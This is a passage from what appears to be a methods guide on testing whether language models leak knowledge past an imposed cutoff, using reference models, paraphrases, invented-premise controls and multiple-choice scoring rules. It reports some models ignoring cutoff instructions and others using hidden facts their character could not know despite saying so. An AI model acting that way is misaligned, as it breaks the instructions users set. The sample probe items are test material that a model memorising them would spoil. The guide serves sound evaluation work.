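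A model with perfect memory has no remaining error, so its covariance is zero, as it is for a well-calibrated model with no memory. The diagnostic would miss a model that has memorised that Musk bought Twitter. Overconfidence pushes the covariance below zero, and in the planted experiment the uncorrected covariance was negative even where leakage existed. The diagnostic worked there only after Zhang and Stadie corrected for overconfidence and compared the two copies. On real forecasts, the result depended on which correction they used, so they recommend the diagnostic only as a supporting check.

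### How much of *Simulated Ignorance Fails* survives?

The conclusion that instructions don't fully remove later knowledge still holds, and one piece of evidence for it can be judged without a reference. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash said it was certain and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' votes to ratify, which took place after the imposed cutoff.

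The test on questions from late 2024 is also fairly strong. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training cutoff the paper gives as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in others, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. Both models answered the same questions, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. On later questions, whose answers neither model could know, DeepSeek scored about 0.23 and GPT-5.1 about 0.21, so DeepSeek wasn't simply the better forecaster.

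These figures allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate. DeepSeek's score worsened by about 0.09 between the two periods and GPT-5.1's by less than 0.01, which leaves about 0.09 as possible leakage. Each model's score also worsened suddenly around its own training cutoff rather than on a shared date, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. These changes are two to three times as large as the gaps that Zhang and Stadie found without leakage. But the estimate uses two models from different companies, and nobody checked that their scores would otherwise have changed in parallel. DeepSeek also had more recent background information for those months.

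The 48% figure is much weaker. All the questions had the same imposed cutoff of January 2023, so the models had to forecast at least two years ahead for the later questions, but at most 16 months ahead for the earlier ones. Even a model that obeyed the cutoff perfectly would probably do worse on the later questions. The researchers point out that human forecasters found both groups about equally hard, scoring 0.232 and 0.243. But those forecasters answered soon after each question opened, with up-to-date news, so their scores don't show how hard the questions were to forecast from January 2023.

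Some of what Zhang and Stadie count as legitimate recent knowledge is leakage in a probe bank. For example, under an imposed cutoff of January 2023, a model that uses opinion polls from 2024 is leaking even if it never learned who won the election. Their prompts imposed no cutoff, so their results don't show whether instructing a model to observe one works. The remaining gap of 0.07 combines the effects of remembered outcomes, later background knowledge and the longer forecasting distance, which the experiment can't separate.

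### Moving the question to a fictional date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) change the date in the prompt instead of using a second model. In one prompt, they tell a model to use no knowledge from after May 2002 and that today is 15 May 2005. They give it current interest rates, growth and inflation, and ask it to forecast the interest rate a year later. The other prompt has the same figures and knowledge cutoff, but gives today's date as 15 February 2030. If the model uses only the figures and what it knew by 2002, the two forecasts should be about the same.

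Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts for each prompt on 80 dates. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed because their forecasts changed with the date. This suggests that the real date helped the models recall what had happened next. But a model might also treat 2030 differently for harmless reasons, or take "today" to mean its knowledge cutoff. A model that leaks can still pass if it uses the same later knowledge in both forecasts.

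The test suits probes that supply all the facts needed for a forecast. It doesn't work for "Who owns Twitter?", because nobody knows who will own Twitter in 2030.

### Choosing a reference

The easier it is to reach the later answer without memory of the event, the more closely the reference model has to resemble the tested model. Even a small model with no such memory is enough to confirm that the answer to an open question about a surprising event is hard to guess, but for a forecast the developer needs a reference model with similar ability and background knowledge.

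| Kind of probe | Reference to use | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Open question with a surprising later answer, such as Twitter's owner | A memory-free model with the same cutoff; the later answer should almost never appear | Check that it knows the subject at all |
| Yes-or-no question, or a choice between a few answers | A memory-free model on exactly the same items | Don't assume that ignorance means 50% |
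| Forecast given as a probability | A well-matched model with an earlier training cutoff, or forecasts recorded before the outcome | A weak control exaggerates leakage |
| Forecast from figures in the prompt | The same model and figures with a fictional date | The model may react to the date itself |
| Indirect question, such as when Twitter should publish its results | The same question about a similar company that nobody took over | Check that the model knows the usual schedule |
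| Question about an event before the imposed cutoff | The same model with no imposed cutoff | This measures over-refusal, not leakage |

Events after the model's training cutoff are a useful extra reference for any probe that asks about an outcome later than the imposed cutoff. The developer should use the same interval between the imposed cutoff and the event for both the original and the newer events. For example, a probe about October 2022 with a cutoff ten months earlier can be fairly compared with a probe about a newer event that also has a ten-month gap. Matching the intervals removes the difference in forecasting distance that weakened the 48% figure, but the model will still know less about the background to the newer event.

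## How should one fact be asked in different wordings?

A bank that asks "Who owns Twitter?" in only one wording can't show whether a good answer depends on that wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions. On a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right 38.3% of the time in the original wording and 37.4% of the time on average across all wordings. But the verdict on its answer (right, wrong or not attempted) varied between wordings for 29.7% of the questions, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out.

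Some of that variation is harmless. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.0% on the same questions, but its verdict varied on 8.2% of them because it sometimes gave a wrong answer and sometimes none. A leakage test only needs to detect whether the answer leaks in some wordings and not in others.

### What counts as a paraphrase

A valid paraphrase keeps the fact, the cutoff and the right answer the same, and adds no hint. A leakage probe has one right answer with the imposed cutoff and another without it, and a paraphrase must preserve both. For the Twitter question, the answer is the shareholders with the cutoff and Musk without it. The table gives five wordings that pass and two that don't. Every prompt also includes the 2021 cutoff.

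| Wording | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns Twitter? | Keep | The plain form |
| Who does Twitter belong to? | Keep | A different verb |
| Tell me who the owner or owners of Twitter are. | Keep | A request that leaves the number of owners open |
| I'm comparing social media companies. Who has ownership of Twitter? | Keep | A harmless reason for asking |
| hey quick one, who is twitter owned by | Keep | Casual typing |
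| Who is Twitter's new owner? | Reject | It reveals a sale, and at the end of 2021 there was no new owner to name |
| Who owned Twitter at the end of 2021? | Reject | The answer is the shareholders even without a cutoff, so the model has nothing to withhold |

Hints can be subtler than this. "Who owns Twitter these days?" leaves both answers possible but suggests that the ownership has changed. "Who owns X?" looks fine to a reviewer who is thinking about the present, but the new name reveals a later event.

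### Rewording the question, the instruction or the task

The developer can also keep the question and reword the cutoff instruction, for example from "Your knowledge ends on 31 December 2021" to "Use only information available by 31 December 2021". Or the developer can change what the model has to do with the same fact.

| Task | Prompt | Possible leak |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz question | Who owns Twitter? | Naming Musk |
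| Summary | Summarise Twitter's business in 100 words. | Mentioning the takeover |
| Letter | Draft a letter to Twitter's owners about dividends. | Addressing it to Musk |
| Plan | Plan how a pension fund could buy a small stake in Twitter. | Explaining that the shares have left the stock market |

These tasks differ in more than wording. A summary can avoid a leak by leaving out the ownership, while the plan requires the model to work out what the ownership implies. The gap between direct and indirect questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* shows how much this can matter. The match between task and training matters too. *DUET* (2026) tests whether a model has unlearned facts about Harry Potter by asking it to continue a passage rather than answer a question. The version that did best overall had been trained on statements instead of question-and-answer pairs, which made its training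 more like the test.

Work on unlearning often groups these changes together. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) lists rephrasings, indirect questions and contextual clues among the ways to recover knowledge that a model seems to have lost. This grouping makes sense when the aim is to recover the knowledge by any means. In a probe bank, a clue about a later event supplies part of the answer, so a question that contains one should count as a leading question.

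The developer should vary the question wording and the cutoff instruction separately. Testing every combination of five wordings and three instructions takes 15 prompts per event, or 3,000 for the 200 events. Testing all five wordings with one instruction, and the other two instructions with one wording, takes seven prompts per event, or 1,400 in total. The smaller design can't detect an instruction that fails only with certain wordings.

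### Writing and checking the wordings

1. Start from the fact. Give each writer the subject, the cutoff, the earlier answer and the later answer, but no training prompt. No wording should serve as the original from which the others derive. Most models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) scored lower on paraphrased benchmark questions than on the originals, although average accuracy was the same, 54%, on the first and last paraphrases. The original wording may have been easier because models had seen it in training.

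2. Use several people or models. In one experiment in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the rewordings for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing. Both worked from the same 25 questions, so only the wording was new. Faghih and colleagues used one model but varied its instructions, asking for a different sentence structure in some cases and a different tone, such as formal or casual, in others.

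3. Remove near-copies. Faghih and colleagues divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter question and kept only paraphrases that scored below 0.8. "Who does Twitter belong to?" shares two of the three words in "Who owns Twitter?" and passes with 0.67. "So who owns Twitter?" shares all three and fails. The rule is crude for such short questions, because one word changes the score by a third.

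4. Check equivalence in both directions. Faghih and colleagues used a language model as a judge, then a second model that estimated whether each question implied the other. A one-way check can miss added details. "Who is Twitter's new owner?" implies that somebody owns Twitter, but "Who owns Twitter?" doesn't imply that the owner is new. For a cutoff probe, the judge should also write out the right answer to each wording with and without the cutoff, using the source articles.

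5. Check that no answer has slipped in. Show each wording to somebody who has only the facts from before the cutoff, and ask what it suggests about later events. A search for words such as "Musk", "X" and "takeover" will catch the obvious cases.

6. Have a person read every wording. On about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with the automatic checks of Faghih and colleagues 92–98% of the time, depending on the dataset. At that rate, 1,000 wordings could include 20 to 80 mistakes.

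7. Freeze the set before testing any model. If a faulty wording turns up later, drop it for every model and record the change. Replacing wordings because their results look odd would fit the bank to the models it is supposed to test.

### How the wording of the cutoff affects leakage

Ding and colleagues found less leakage with explicit restrictions, such as "Use only information available before May 1, 2009", than with prompts such as "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Placing the cutoff before the question also worked better than placing it after, which is surprising because the later position is closer to the answer. They show both effects in a chart without error bars and don't give the sizes in the text.

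They conclude that models respond to the surface wording of an instruction and have no stable grasp of a cutoff. That may be right, but length or repetition could also explain part of the difference in results. All five explicit examples in their appendix state the restriction twice, once as what to use and once as what to leave out, while the "assume today is" examples are a single short phrase. "Assume today is" also doesn't state the ban on later facts, so it is arguably a weaker instruction and not a paraphrase.

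The best wording can also depend on the model. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* compares two cutoff instructions on the same indirect questions. Switching from one to the other raised GPT-4o's success rate from 14.4% to 20.1% but lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 15.2% to 12.5%. This reversed the order of the two models, so a bank with a single instruction could rank models incorrectly.

Even the order of steps in a prompt can matter. Asai and colleagues added two recall steps to the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 89.5% of questions about historical events when it restated its cutoff first and 83.1% when it recalled dated facts first.

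A developer whose product always uses one cutoff instruction should test that exact instruction in its usual position. If users write their own instructions, the bank should include both explicit cutoff instructions and "assume today is" versions, placed both before and after the question, with separate results for each.

### A test with three fixed rewrites

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording questions could recover knowledge that a model had been trained to forget. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images as well as text, and the knowledge was about invented people with photos and biographies. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three versions of each test question. Each version had to ask for the same detail about the same person without adding facts, answers or answer options. The researchers then kept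 these versions fixed.

Rewording the questions did not bring back the facts the model had unlearned. Before unlearning, the model got 61.67% of 120 multiple-choice questions right in their original wording. After unlearning, it got 5.00% right in the original wording and 3.89% in the rewrites. On 50 open questions, its ROUGE-L score, which measures how far an answer shares words with the reference answer in the same order, fell from 0.080 in the original wording to 0.063 in the rewrites.

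The rewrite test is only modest evidence that wording doesn't matter. Chen and colleagues report it for one model and one unlearning method, and they don't give the model's score on the rewrites before unlearning, so the rewrites could be harder than the original questions. The model also declined to answer 70% of the original multiple-choice questions. When it had to choose an option, its accuracy rose from 5.00% to 15.83%, which is still below the 25% expected by chance. The rewrite result may therefore partly show that the model still refuses when questions are reworded.

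Unlearning was much less effective on the benchmark's own test set, which paraphrases the questions and alters the photos. The same model still answered 40.00% correctly, down from 60.83% before unlearning. The altered photos may explain why accuracy stayed so much higher here, but the test also changes the wording, so it can't separate the two effects.

The comparison with cutoffs is even looser. A model that has to forget a person can decline every question about them, but a model with a 2021 cutoff has to keep answering that shareholders own Twitter. Each rewording has to preserve the date as well as the question, and the result doesn't show whether a model could give that answer in all five wordings.

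The 3.89% also appears to be an average, since it matches 14 right answers out of 360. Those 14 answers could come from as few as 5 of the 120 questions or as many as 14, so the model could have answered anywhere from 4.2% to 11.7% of the questions correctly in at least one rewrite.

### Three summaries across wordings

Average leakage is the share of all answers that leak. Leakage on any wording is the share of events with a leak in at least one wording. The spread is the share of events with a leak in some wordings but not all. In the table, two hypothetical models each answer questions about 200 events in five wordings, and each leaks in 100 of its 1,000 answers.

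| | Where the leaks occur | Average | Any wording | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 events, in all five wordings | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Model B | 100 events, in one wording each | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Users who ask one question each would see the same amount of leakage from Model A and Model B. But Model A's leakage depends on the event, while Model B's depends on the wording, so the developer would need to change each model's training differently.

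Leakage on any wording can only stay the same or rise as the developer adds wordings, because a new wording can expose another event but can't undo an earlier leak. If each of $k$ wordings leaked independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each wording independently has a $p = 10\%$ chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 10% for one wording, 41% for five and 79% for 15. Wordings of the same question tend to leak together, so the chance usually rises more slowly than this.

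*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a fact as forgotten only if no wording recovers it. It uses 15 paraphrases and asks each one both alone and after three answered questions about facts the model is supposed to keep. Compared with asking a single question, this raised measured recall by up to 43% for unlearned models. Much of the increase probably comes from asking more often, because recall also rose by 31% for the original model, which had unlearned nothing. The strict standard suits deleting personal data, where one successful question is enough to do harm. For most uses of a cutoff, the average across wordings is the better main figure.

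Results for any wording are comparable only if they use the same number of wordings. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, give a formula that helps when the numbers differ. If an event leaked in $c$ of $n$ wordings, the chance that a random choice of $k$ of them includes a leak is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If an event leaks in only one of five wordings, two wordings chosen at random have a 40% chance of revealing the leak. Averaged over all 200 events, Model B's detected leak rate falls from 50% with five wordings to 20% with two, while Model A's stays at 10%.

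Reisizadeh and colleagues designed the formula for repeated answers to one prompt. They found that unlearned models that seemed safe when they always chose the most likely next word often leaked when they chose words with some randomness, as most chatbots do. A single answer per wording therefore mixes the effect of the wording with chance. The developer can separate the two by asking every wording the same number of times and checking whether answers vary more between wordings than within one.

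Asking a question more times also gives a model more chances to guess the answer. One question in the study was about the new number of a Polish bus route, which changed from 666 to 669. A model retrained without the relevant news articles still gave the right number in at least one of 64 attempts. A comparison model that hasn't learned the fact therefore needs the same wordings and the same number of attempts as the tested model.

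## What do leading and multiple-choice questions measure when they contain the answer?

"Who is Twitter's new owner?" fails as a paraphrase of "Who owns Twitter?" because it hints at a sale. Leading questions include such hints deliberately, for example by asking why Elon Musk bought Twitter, and multiple-choice questions list his name among the options. A probe bank should include leading questions because users often mention events after a model's cutoff as if everyone knew about them, and multiple-choice questions because a model may recognise a name it can't produce.

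When the question contains the later answer, the model can give that answer without remembering it. It may agree with the user, rule out the other options or guess. All of these look like leakage, so the developer has to measure how often they happen when there is no leakage.

### A question that gives the event away

A date question in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues asks exactly when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground off Italy, killing 32 people. The ship struck a rock on 13 January 2012. When told to assume that the current date was 11 January, GPT-4o answered 13 January, which is a leak.

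But the question already includes the wreck, the place and the death toll, so the model can leak only the date. A model that replies "I don't know", as the prompt allows, has withheld the date, but it might still have mentioned the wreck if the user hadn't. A better test would be to ask "Can I book a cruise on the Costa Concordia for March 2012?" Under the same cutoff, the model should treat the ship as still in service, and any mention of the accident is a leak.

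Asking what the date "was" also conflicts with the cutoff, because it treats the wreck as past when the prompt places it two days in the future. A model that gives the date may have ignored the cutoff, or may have taken the question as evidence that the wreck had already happened.

Liu and colleagues also print the item with an assumed date of 28 January, which makes 13 January the correct answer. The assumed date probably comes from a worked example in one of their prompts, where the wreck illustrates what information a model may use. This version still contains later information, because divers had recovered only 17 bodies by 28 January. Developers should therefore check the date of every detail in a question, as well as the date of its answer.

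A question that asks for an exact date is at least hard to answer by guessing. "Did the Costa Concordia run aground in January 2012?" is a much worse question, because a model that agrees with everything would get it right.

### Pairing true premises with invented ones

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "Why did Elon Musk buy Twitter?" presupposes that he bought it. So do "Musk regrets buying Twitter" and "Musk doesn't regret buying Twitter", and the usual test for a presupposition is whether it still holds when the sentence is negated. To reject a presupposition, a model has to object to the question, and many models tend to answer it helpfully instead.

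If a model with a 2021 cutoff explains why Musk bought Twitter, its training data may have included the purchase, or it may just be accepting the question's premise. An invented-fact control helps to distinguish the two. For each true premise, the developer writes an equally plausible one about something that never happened and asks about it in the same way.

| True later premise | Invented premise |
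|---|---|
| Why did Elon Musk buy Twitter in October 2022? | Why did Jeff Bezos buy Pinterest in October 2022? |
| How did gamers react when Microsoft said it would buy Activision? | How did gamers react when Google said it would buy Electronic Arts? |
| How did fans in Argentina celebrate winning the 2022 World Cup? | How did fans in Brazil celebrate winning the 2022 World Cup? |

A model accepts a premise if it answers as though the event had happened. It doesn't accept the premise if it replies that it knows of no such event. The measure of interest is the difference between the two acceptance rates:

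$$\Delta = A_{\text{true}} - A_{\text{invented}}.$$

Suppose the developer's model accepts 30% of the true premises and 22% of the invented ones. Most of the 30% could be ordinary agreement, which makes it less alarming than it would be on its own. The remaining 8 percentage points may reflect knowledge. With 200 pairs, that is 60 acceptances against 44, and the rates don't show which 16 of the 60 are the extra ones. The difference could also be due to chance. If the two answers in a pair were unrelated, its 95% interval would run from about −1 to 17 points.

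Details that the user didn't supply are stronger evidence. If the model adds that Musk paid $44 billion, it probably remembers the price. The developer should count such additions separately and check how often the model makes up a price for Pinterest.

The difference can also be negative. Suppose cutoff training has taught a model to avoid real later events, so that it accepts 10% of the true premises but still accepts 22% of the invented ones. It could hardly treat the two differently without remembering some of the real events. A model that denies the Pinterest purchase but says it "can't confirm" the Twitter one is also treating them differently, so the developer should record denials and refusals to confirm separately.

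#### Separating knowledge from willingness to agree

The difference in rates depends partly on how agreeable the model is. A model that accepts almost nothing can't show a large difference, and neither can one that accepts almost everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, offers a measure called d-prime that tries to remove this effect:

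$$d' = z(A_{\text{true}}) - z(A_{\text{invented}}).$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means the model accepts true and invented premises equally often. In the example, $z(30\%) = -0.52$ and $z(22\%) = -0.77$, so $d'$ is 0.25, which is small.

The table adds a second invented example, in which the developer tests a model before and after cutoff training.

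| | True premises accepted | Invented premises accepted | Difference | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 30% | 22% | 8 points | 0.25 |
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 0.51 |
| After training | 20% | 8% | 12 points | 0.56 |

Training cut the difference from 20 points to 12 but hardly changed $d'$. The model therefore distinguishes real events from invented ones about as well as before and has mostly become less willing to agree. Users would still benefit, since the model now confirms far fewer later events, but it might return to its old answers if a user pressed it harder.

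The measure assumes that a model's inclination to accept a premise follows two bell curves of equal width, one for true premises and one for invented ones, and that the model accepts anything above some threshold. This may not hold for a language model, so the developer should always report the two rates next to $d'$. The formula also gives no finite value if either rate is exactly 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each number of acceptances and 1 to each total, which turns 0 out of 200 into about 0.25%.

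#### What happens if the pairs don't match

The comparison works only if the two premises are equally believable to someone who knows neither outcome. If the invented premises are less plausible, a model with no memory of either outcome will accept the true ones more often and will appear to leak. If they are more plausible, they can hide real leakage. The Pinterest pair may have the first problem, because Musk was already one of Twitter's best-known users in 2021, while Bezos had no such link with Pinterest.

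The writer can match the premises in each pair on length, detail, the fame of the people and the time since the cutoff. Plausibility is harder to judge, because anybody who knows that Musk bought Twitter will find it easy to believe. A memory-free model avoids this problem because its training text ends before the events. If it accepts both halves of the pairs equally often, the matching is probably good. If it accepts 27% of the true premises and 22% of the invented ones, then about 5 of the tested model's 8 points may come from plausibility, leaving 3. If it accepts the invented premises 5 points more often, the corrected difference is 13.

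This check only works with a model that sometimes objects to a premise, because a small model that accepts 98% of premises will give equal rates however badly the pairs match. It is also best to run the check and replace badly matched pairs before testing the main model, so that the main model's results can't influence which pairs stay.

Knowledge can also affect how a model responds to the invented premises. A model that remembers Argentina's win has a good reason to reject a question that assumes Brazil won. The 22% acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure guessing alone, and it might have been higher without memory. The test still works, because rejecting Brazil's win based on a remembered result is also leakage. But this is another reason to run the memory-free model, whose acceptance of the invented premises can't depend on the outcome.

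The same control would improve some yes-or-no tests. With the basic instruction, Llama 3.3 70B failed on about a third of the historical events used by Asai and colleagues when the cutoff fell just before the year of the event. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model says yes to anything that sounds like a battle. Testing it on a matching set of invented battles would show how many failures have this cause.

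### Characters who know too much

Role-play has the same problem when a character shouldn't know the rest of the story. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) places 14 characters from four series of novels at fixed points in their stories and has 10,895 interview questions for them. Many of the questions about the future are leading. One question for Harry Potter in his first year at school is who his wife is, and another is how he felt when he and his friend Ron took an enchanted car to school, which happens the following year.

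The best models of the time often failed to stay in their character's present. On 200 questions about the future, GPT-4o did so 46% of the time with a plain instruction, and no standard prompting method raised any model above 51%. GPT-4o reached 94.5% with a method that first had it work out when the scene takes place, then warned it if the scene lay in the character's future. So the model could usually place events in the right order, but didn't use that ability when it answered in character.

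It is unclear how many of the failures came from memory. TimeChara includes questions with false premises, but only about the past. Ahn and colleagues left them out of the questions about the future because a character can't correct an error about something it doesn't know. That is true, but a false-premise question can serve as a control without a correction. If first-year Harry also described his feelings about a trip in an invented flying boat, the developer would know that the model was going along with the question's premise.

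#### Measuring leakage with twin scenes

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) has a much better baseline. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what they said. The model playing the character can read the Spanish in its prompt but should answer as someone who didn't understand it.

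Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that is identical except for the hidden object and place. A reply counts as using the hidden fact if it names the object or place from its own scene, and as a guess if it names one from the twin. Leakage is the rate of use minus the rate of guessing. If a model always suggests looking in the basement, that reply counts as use in the scene where the basement is the hidden place and as a guess in its twin, so the two cancel out.

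In the main test, 11 open-weight models used speech their character couldn't understand at a rate 67 percentage points above the guessing baseline, and speech it couldn't hear at a rate 72 points above it. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the right object or place, so guessing was almost absent. When asked separately, ten of the 11 models correctly said that the character couldn't understand the speech in at least 87% of scenes, yet they used the speech just as often in those scenes.

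Five of the six proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 were at 1 point or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were below 10. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 36 points in its worst condition. All six used what their characters were allowed to know in about 99% of replies, so the low rates don't come from refusing to answer.

The open models leaked much more when the companion asked for the hidden content. Leakage was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, 53 when the question was only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the question was what to do next. About half of the replies therefore leaked even when nobody had asked for the content.

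Layout mattered even more for some models. In one version of the test for speech the character couldn't hear, Gemma-4-31B's leakage rose from 0 to about 60 points when Zhang changed only how the prompt laid out the state of the scene. On a new set of scenes, it rose from 0 to 96. For Qwen3.8-27B, a different description of the character raised leakage from 9 to 68 points. When Zhang changed the layout, the description, the question and the general instructions together, leakage rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but stayed at or below 1 for the other four proprietary models.

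These figures can't serve as estimates of knowledge-cutoff leakage, because the hidden fact is in the prompt, not in the model's memory. The model can probably use a sentence a few lines above the question more easily than something it read in training. The study's best remedy, removing the hidden fact from the prompt, also doesn't work for facts the model has memorized.

The twin design only partly transfers to probe banks. Zhang can put the mirror in the warehouse in one scene and a different object somewhere else in the next, so each fact serves equally often as the truth and as the control. A probe bank can't swap the roles this way, because a model won't have learned that Bezos bought Twitter unless someone trains it on false reports. The invented premise is therefore always the control, so its plausibility needs a separate check.

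If a change in layout can take a model from no leakage to very high leakage, a bank with all its leading questions in one layout could miss nearly all of the leakage. The developer should put at least some pairs into a second layout, changing the true and invented halves in the same way.

### Designing the options

A multiple-choice probe can have its invented-fact control built in. The table shows one for "Who owns Twitter?" under the 2021 cutoff.

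| Option | Role | What choosing it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Its public shareholders | Earlier answer | The model kept to the cutoff |
| Elon Musk | Later answer | Leakage, agreement with a plausible name or a guess |
| Jeff Bezos | Invented answer | A guess |
| Marc Benioff | Invented answer | A guess |
| Nobody can know this yet | Abstention | Over-refusal, because the owner was public knowledge |

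Suppose the model chooses the later answer on 18% of 200 such questions, and each invented answer on 5% on average. The 13-point difference is the evidence of leakage.

The wrong options must be as believable at the cutoff as the answer that later proved correct. For a question about who bought Twitter, Marc Benioff works fairly well because his company, Salesforce, considered buying it in 2016. If the alternatives to Musk were implausible buyers, such as a pizza chain, a model with no memory of the sale could choose him by elimination. Each wrong option must also be definitely false. Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, would be a bad choice because he already owned some of its shares.

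**Order.** Language models are often biased towards a particular position or letter. If Musk were always option B, a model biased towards B would seem to leak. The developer should rotate the options so that each role appears in each position equally often. A model that always picks the first option then chooses each role 20% of the time, so its excess over chance is zero. Testing 200 events in all five rotations takes 1,000 prompts. Testing each event in one random rotation takes 200, which is enough to estimate an average but not to judge any single event.

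Zhang tested option order in a part of the study where four of the open models chose between two places to search. Moving the hidden object from one place to the other changed the share of choices for that place by 49 to 63 points, depending on why the character couldn't know about it. The effect was 2 to 10 points larger when the place was listed first, but the two orders were tested on different scenes, with only 18 in one group and 14 in the other, so the gap may not be due to order. Each scene and its twin used the same order, so a simple preference for the first option couldn't look like leakage.

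Every multiple-choice question should include the option "not knowable yet". Some questions have no earlier answer, such as who will own Twitter at the end of 2022. Without this option, the model has to guess, and some of its guesses will be right. But if the option appears only where it is correct, its presence gives away the answer. It should therefore also appear in questions about events before the cutoff, where choosing it is over-refusal.

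A second version without the option to abstain is also worth running, because abstaining can hide a lot of knowledge, as GPT-6-Astra's answers to financial questions showed. The two versions need separate scores. The first shows how the model behaves when it is free to decline. In the second, a question about the end of 2022 has no acceptable answer, so choosing Musk is evidence that the model remembers the fact, but not that it is disobeying.

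A model can sometimes find the intended answer from the options alone. The later answer may be longer or more precise than the others because the writer copied it from a news report and made the rest up. To check this, the developer can show the model only the options and ask it to pick the most likely answer. If it picks the later answer more often than the invented ones, something in the list may be revealing it.

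A list containing Musk, Bezos and "its public shareholders" could also easily cue the tested model's recall of the Twitter sale. A memory-free model can't recall the sale, so if it favours Musk, that suggests the wording or general plausibility explains the choice. The developer should rewrite those options before using the question.

### Three rules for scoring the same choice

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* gives its indirect questions two options, the later answer and the earlier one. The model succeeds if its answer changes when it receives the cutoff instruction. Asai and colleagues gave the questions four options and scored them by two rules. Under the Soft rule, the model succeeds if it chooses anything except the answer that is right without a cutoff. Under the Hard rule, it must choose the answer listed as correct for the cutoff.

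The difference between the two scores is the share of choices that were right at neither date. The table gives the percentages for the basic instruction and two of the recall prompts.

| Model | Prompt | Soft | Hard | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Basic instruction | 51.4 | 39.0 | 12.4 |
| | Restate the cutoff | 65.5 | 53.2 | 12.3 |
| | Restate it, then recall dated facts | 65.1 | 58.6 | 6.5 |
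| GPT-4o | Basic instruction | 56.7 | 50.5 | 6.2 |
| | Restate the cutoff | 77.2 | 64.6 | 12.6 |
| | Restate it, then recall dated facts | 74.0 | 66.4 | 7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Basic instruction | 68.3 | 61.6 | 6.7 |
| | Restate the cutoff | 77.6 | 68.4 | 9.2 |
| | Restate it, then recall dated facts | 81.9 | 70.2 | 11.7 |

For Llama and GPT-4o, restating the cutoff worked best under Soft, and adding the recalled facts worked best under Hard. With GPT-4o, restating the cutoff reduced later answers by 20.5 points, but the earlier answer rose by only 14.1 points. The other 6.4 points went to options that were never right. For gpt-oss-120b, recalling the facts and then restating the cutoff worked best under both rules, at 82.4% and 71.2%.

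The Soft rule is very lenient. A model that picked one of the four options at random would succeed 75% of the time, more often than Llama did with any prompt. Under the Hard rule, it would succeed 25% of the time. With two options, a random answer would differ from the model's first answer half the time.

The choice of rule explains only a little of the large gap between GPT-4o's results in the two studies. With only two options, a model that starts with the later answer can change it only by choosing the earlier one, so the two-option rule is closer to Hard. GPT-4o scored 50.5% under Hard, still 36 points above its two-option score. The rest of the gap may come from the extra options or the different selection of questions.

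The rules can disagree on a question with a cutoff at the end of 2009 that asks which country hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations. Suppose the model gives the real host, Equatorial Guinea, when it has no cutoff.

| Answer under the cutoff | Two options, answer changed | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Morocco | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| South Africa | Not offered | Succeeds | Fails |
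| Nigeria | Not offered | Succeeds | Fails |

Soft and Hard score South Africa and Nigeria differently, and Hard, the stricter rule, isn't clearly better here. Morocco wasn't chosen as host until January 2011, so a model that picks it under this cutoff may be leaking that decision, yet all three rules give it credit. South Africa was about to host the 2010 World Cup and would have been a sensible forecast, but Hard marks it wrong. The question needs either a "not knowable yet" option or a later cutoff. With a cutoff at the end of 2013, when Morocco was the confirmed host and hadn't yet lost the tournament, Morocco would be right and South Africa wrong, though Soft would still count South Africa as a success.

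The two-option rule can also count a leak as a success. If a model wrongly answers Morocco without a cutoff and then switches to Equatorial Guinea, the later answer, when given one, it succeeds because its answer changed. The filter that Asai and colleagues used prevents this because every model starts from the later answer.

A developer who reports the shares of later, earlier, invented and "not knowable yet" answers doesn't have to choose between the Soft and Hard rules, because readers can calculate both. Readers can also see when a prompt has reduced leakage by pushing the model towards wrong answers.

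## What should happen when the prompt supplies later information?

Suppose a user pastes a news article from November 2022 into a chat with a model whose imposed cutoff is 31 December 2021, then asks who owns Twitter. The article names Elon Musk as the owner. Whether "Elon Musk" is a good answer depends on what the cutoff is for, so the developer has to decide the cutoff's purpose before writing any probes that supply later information.

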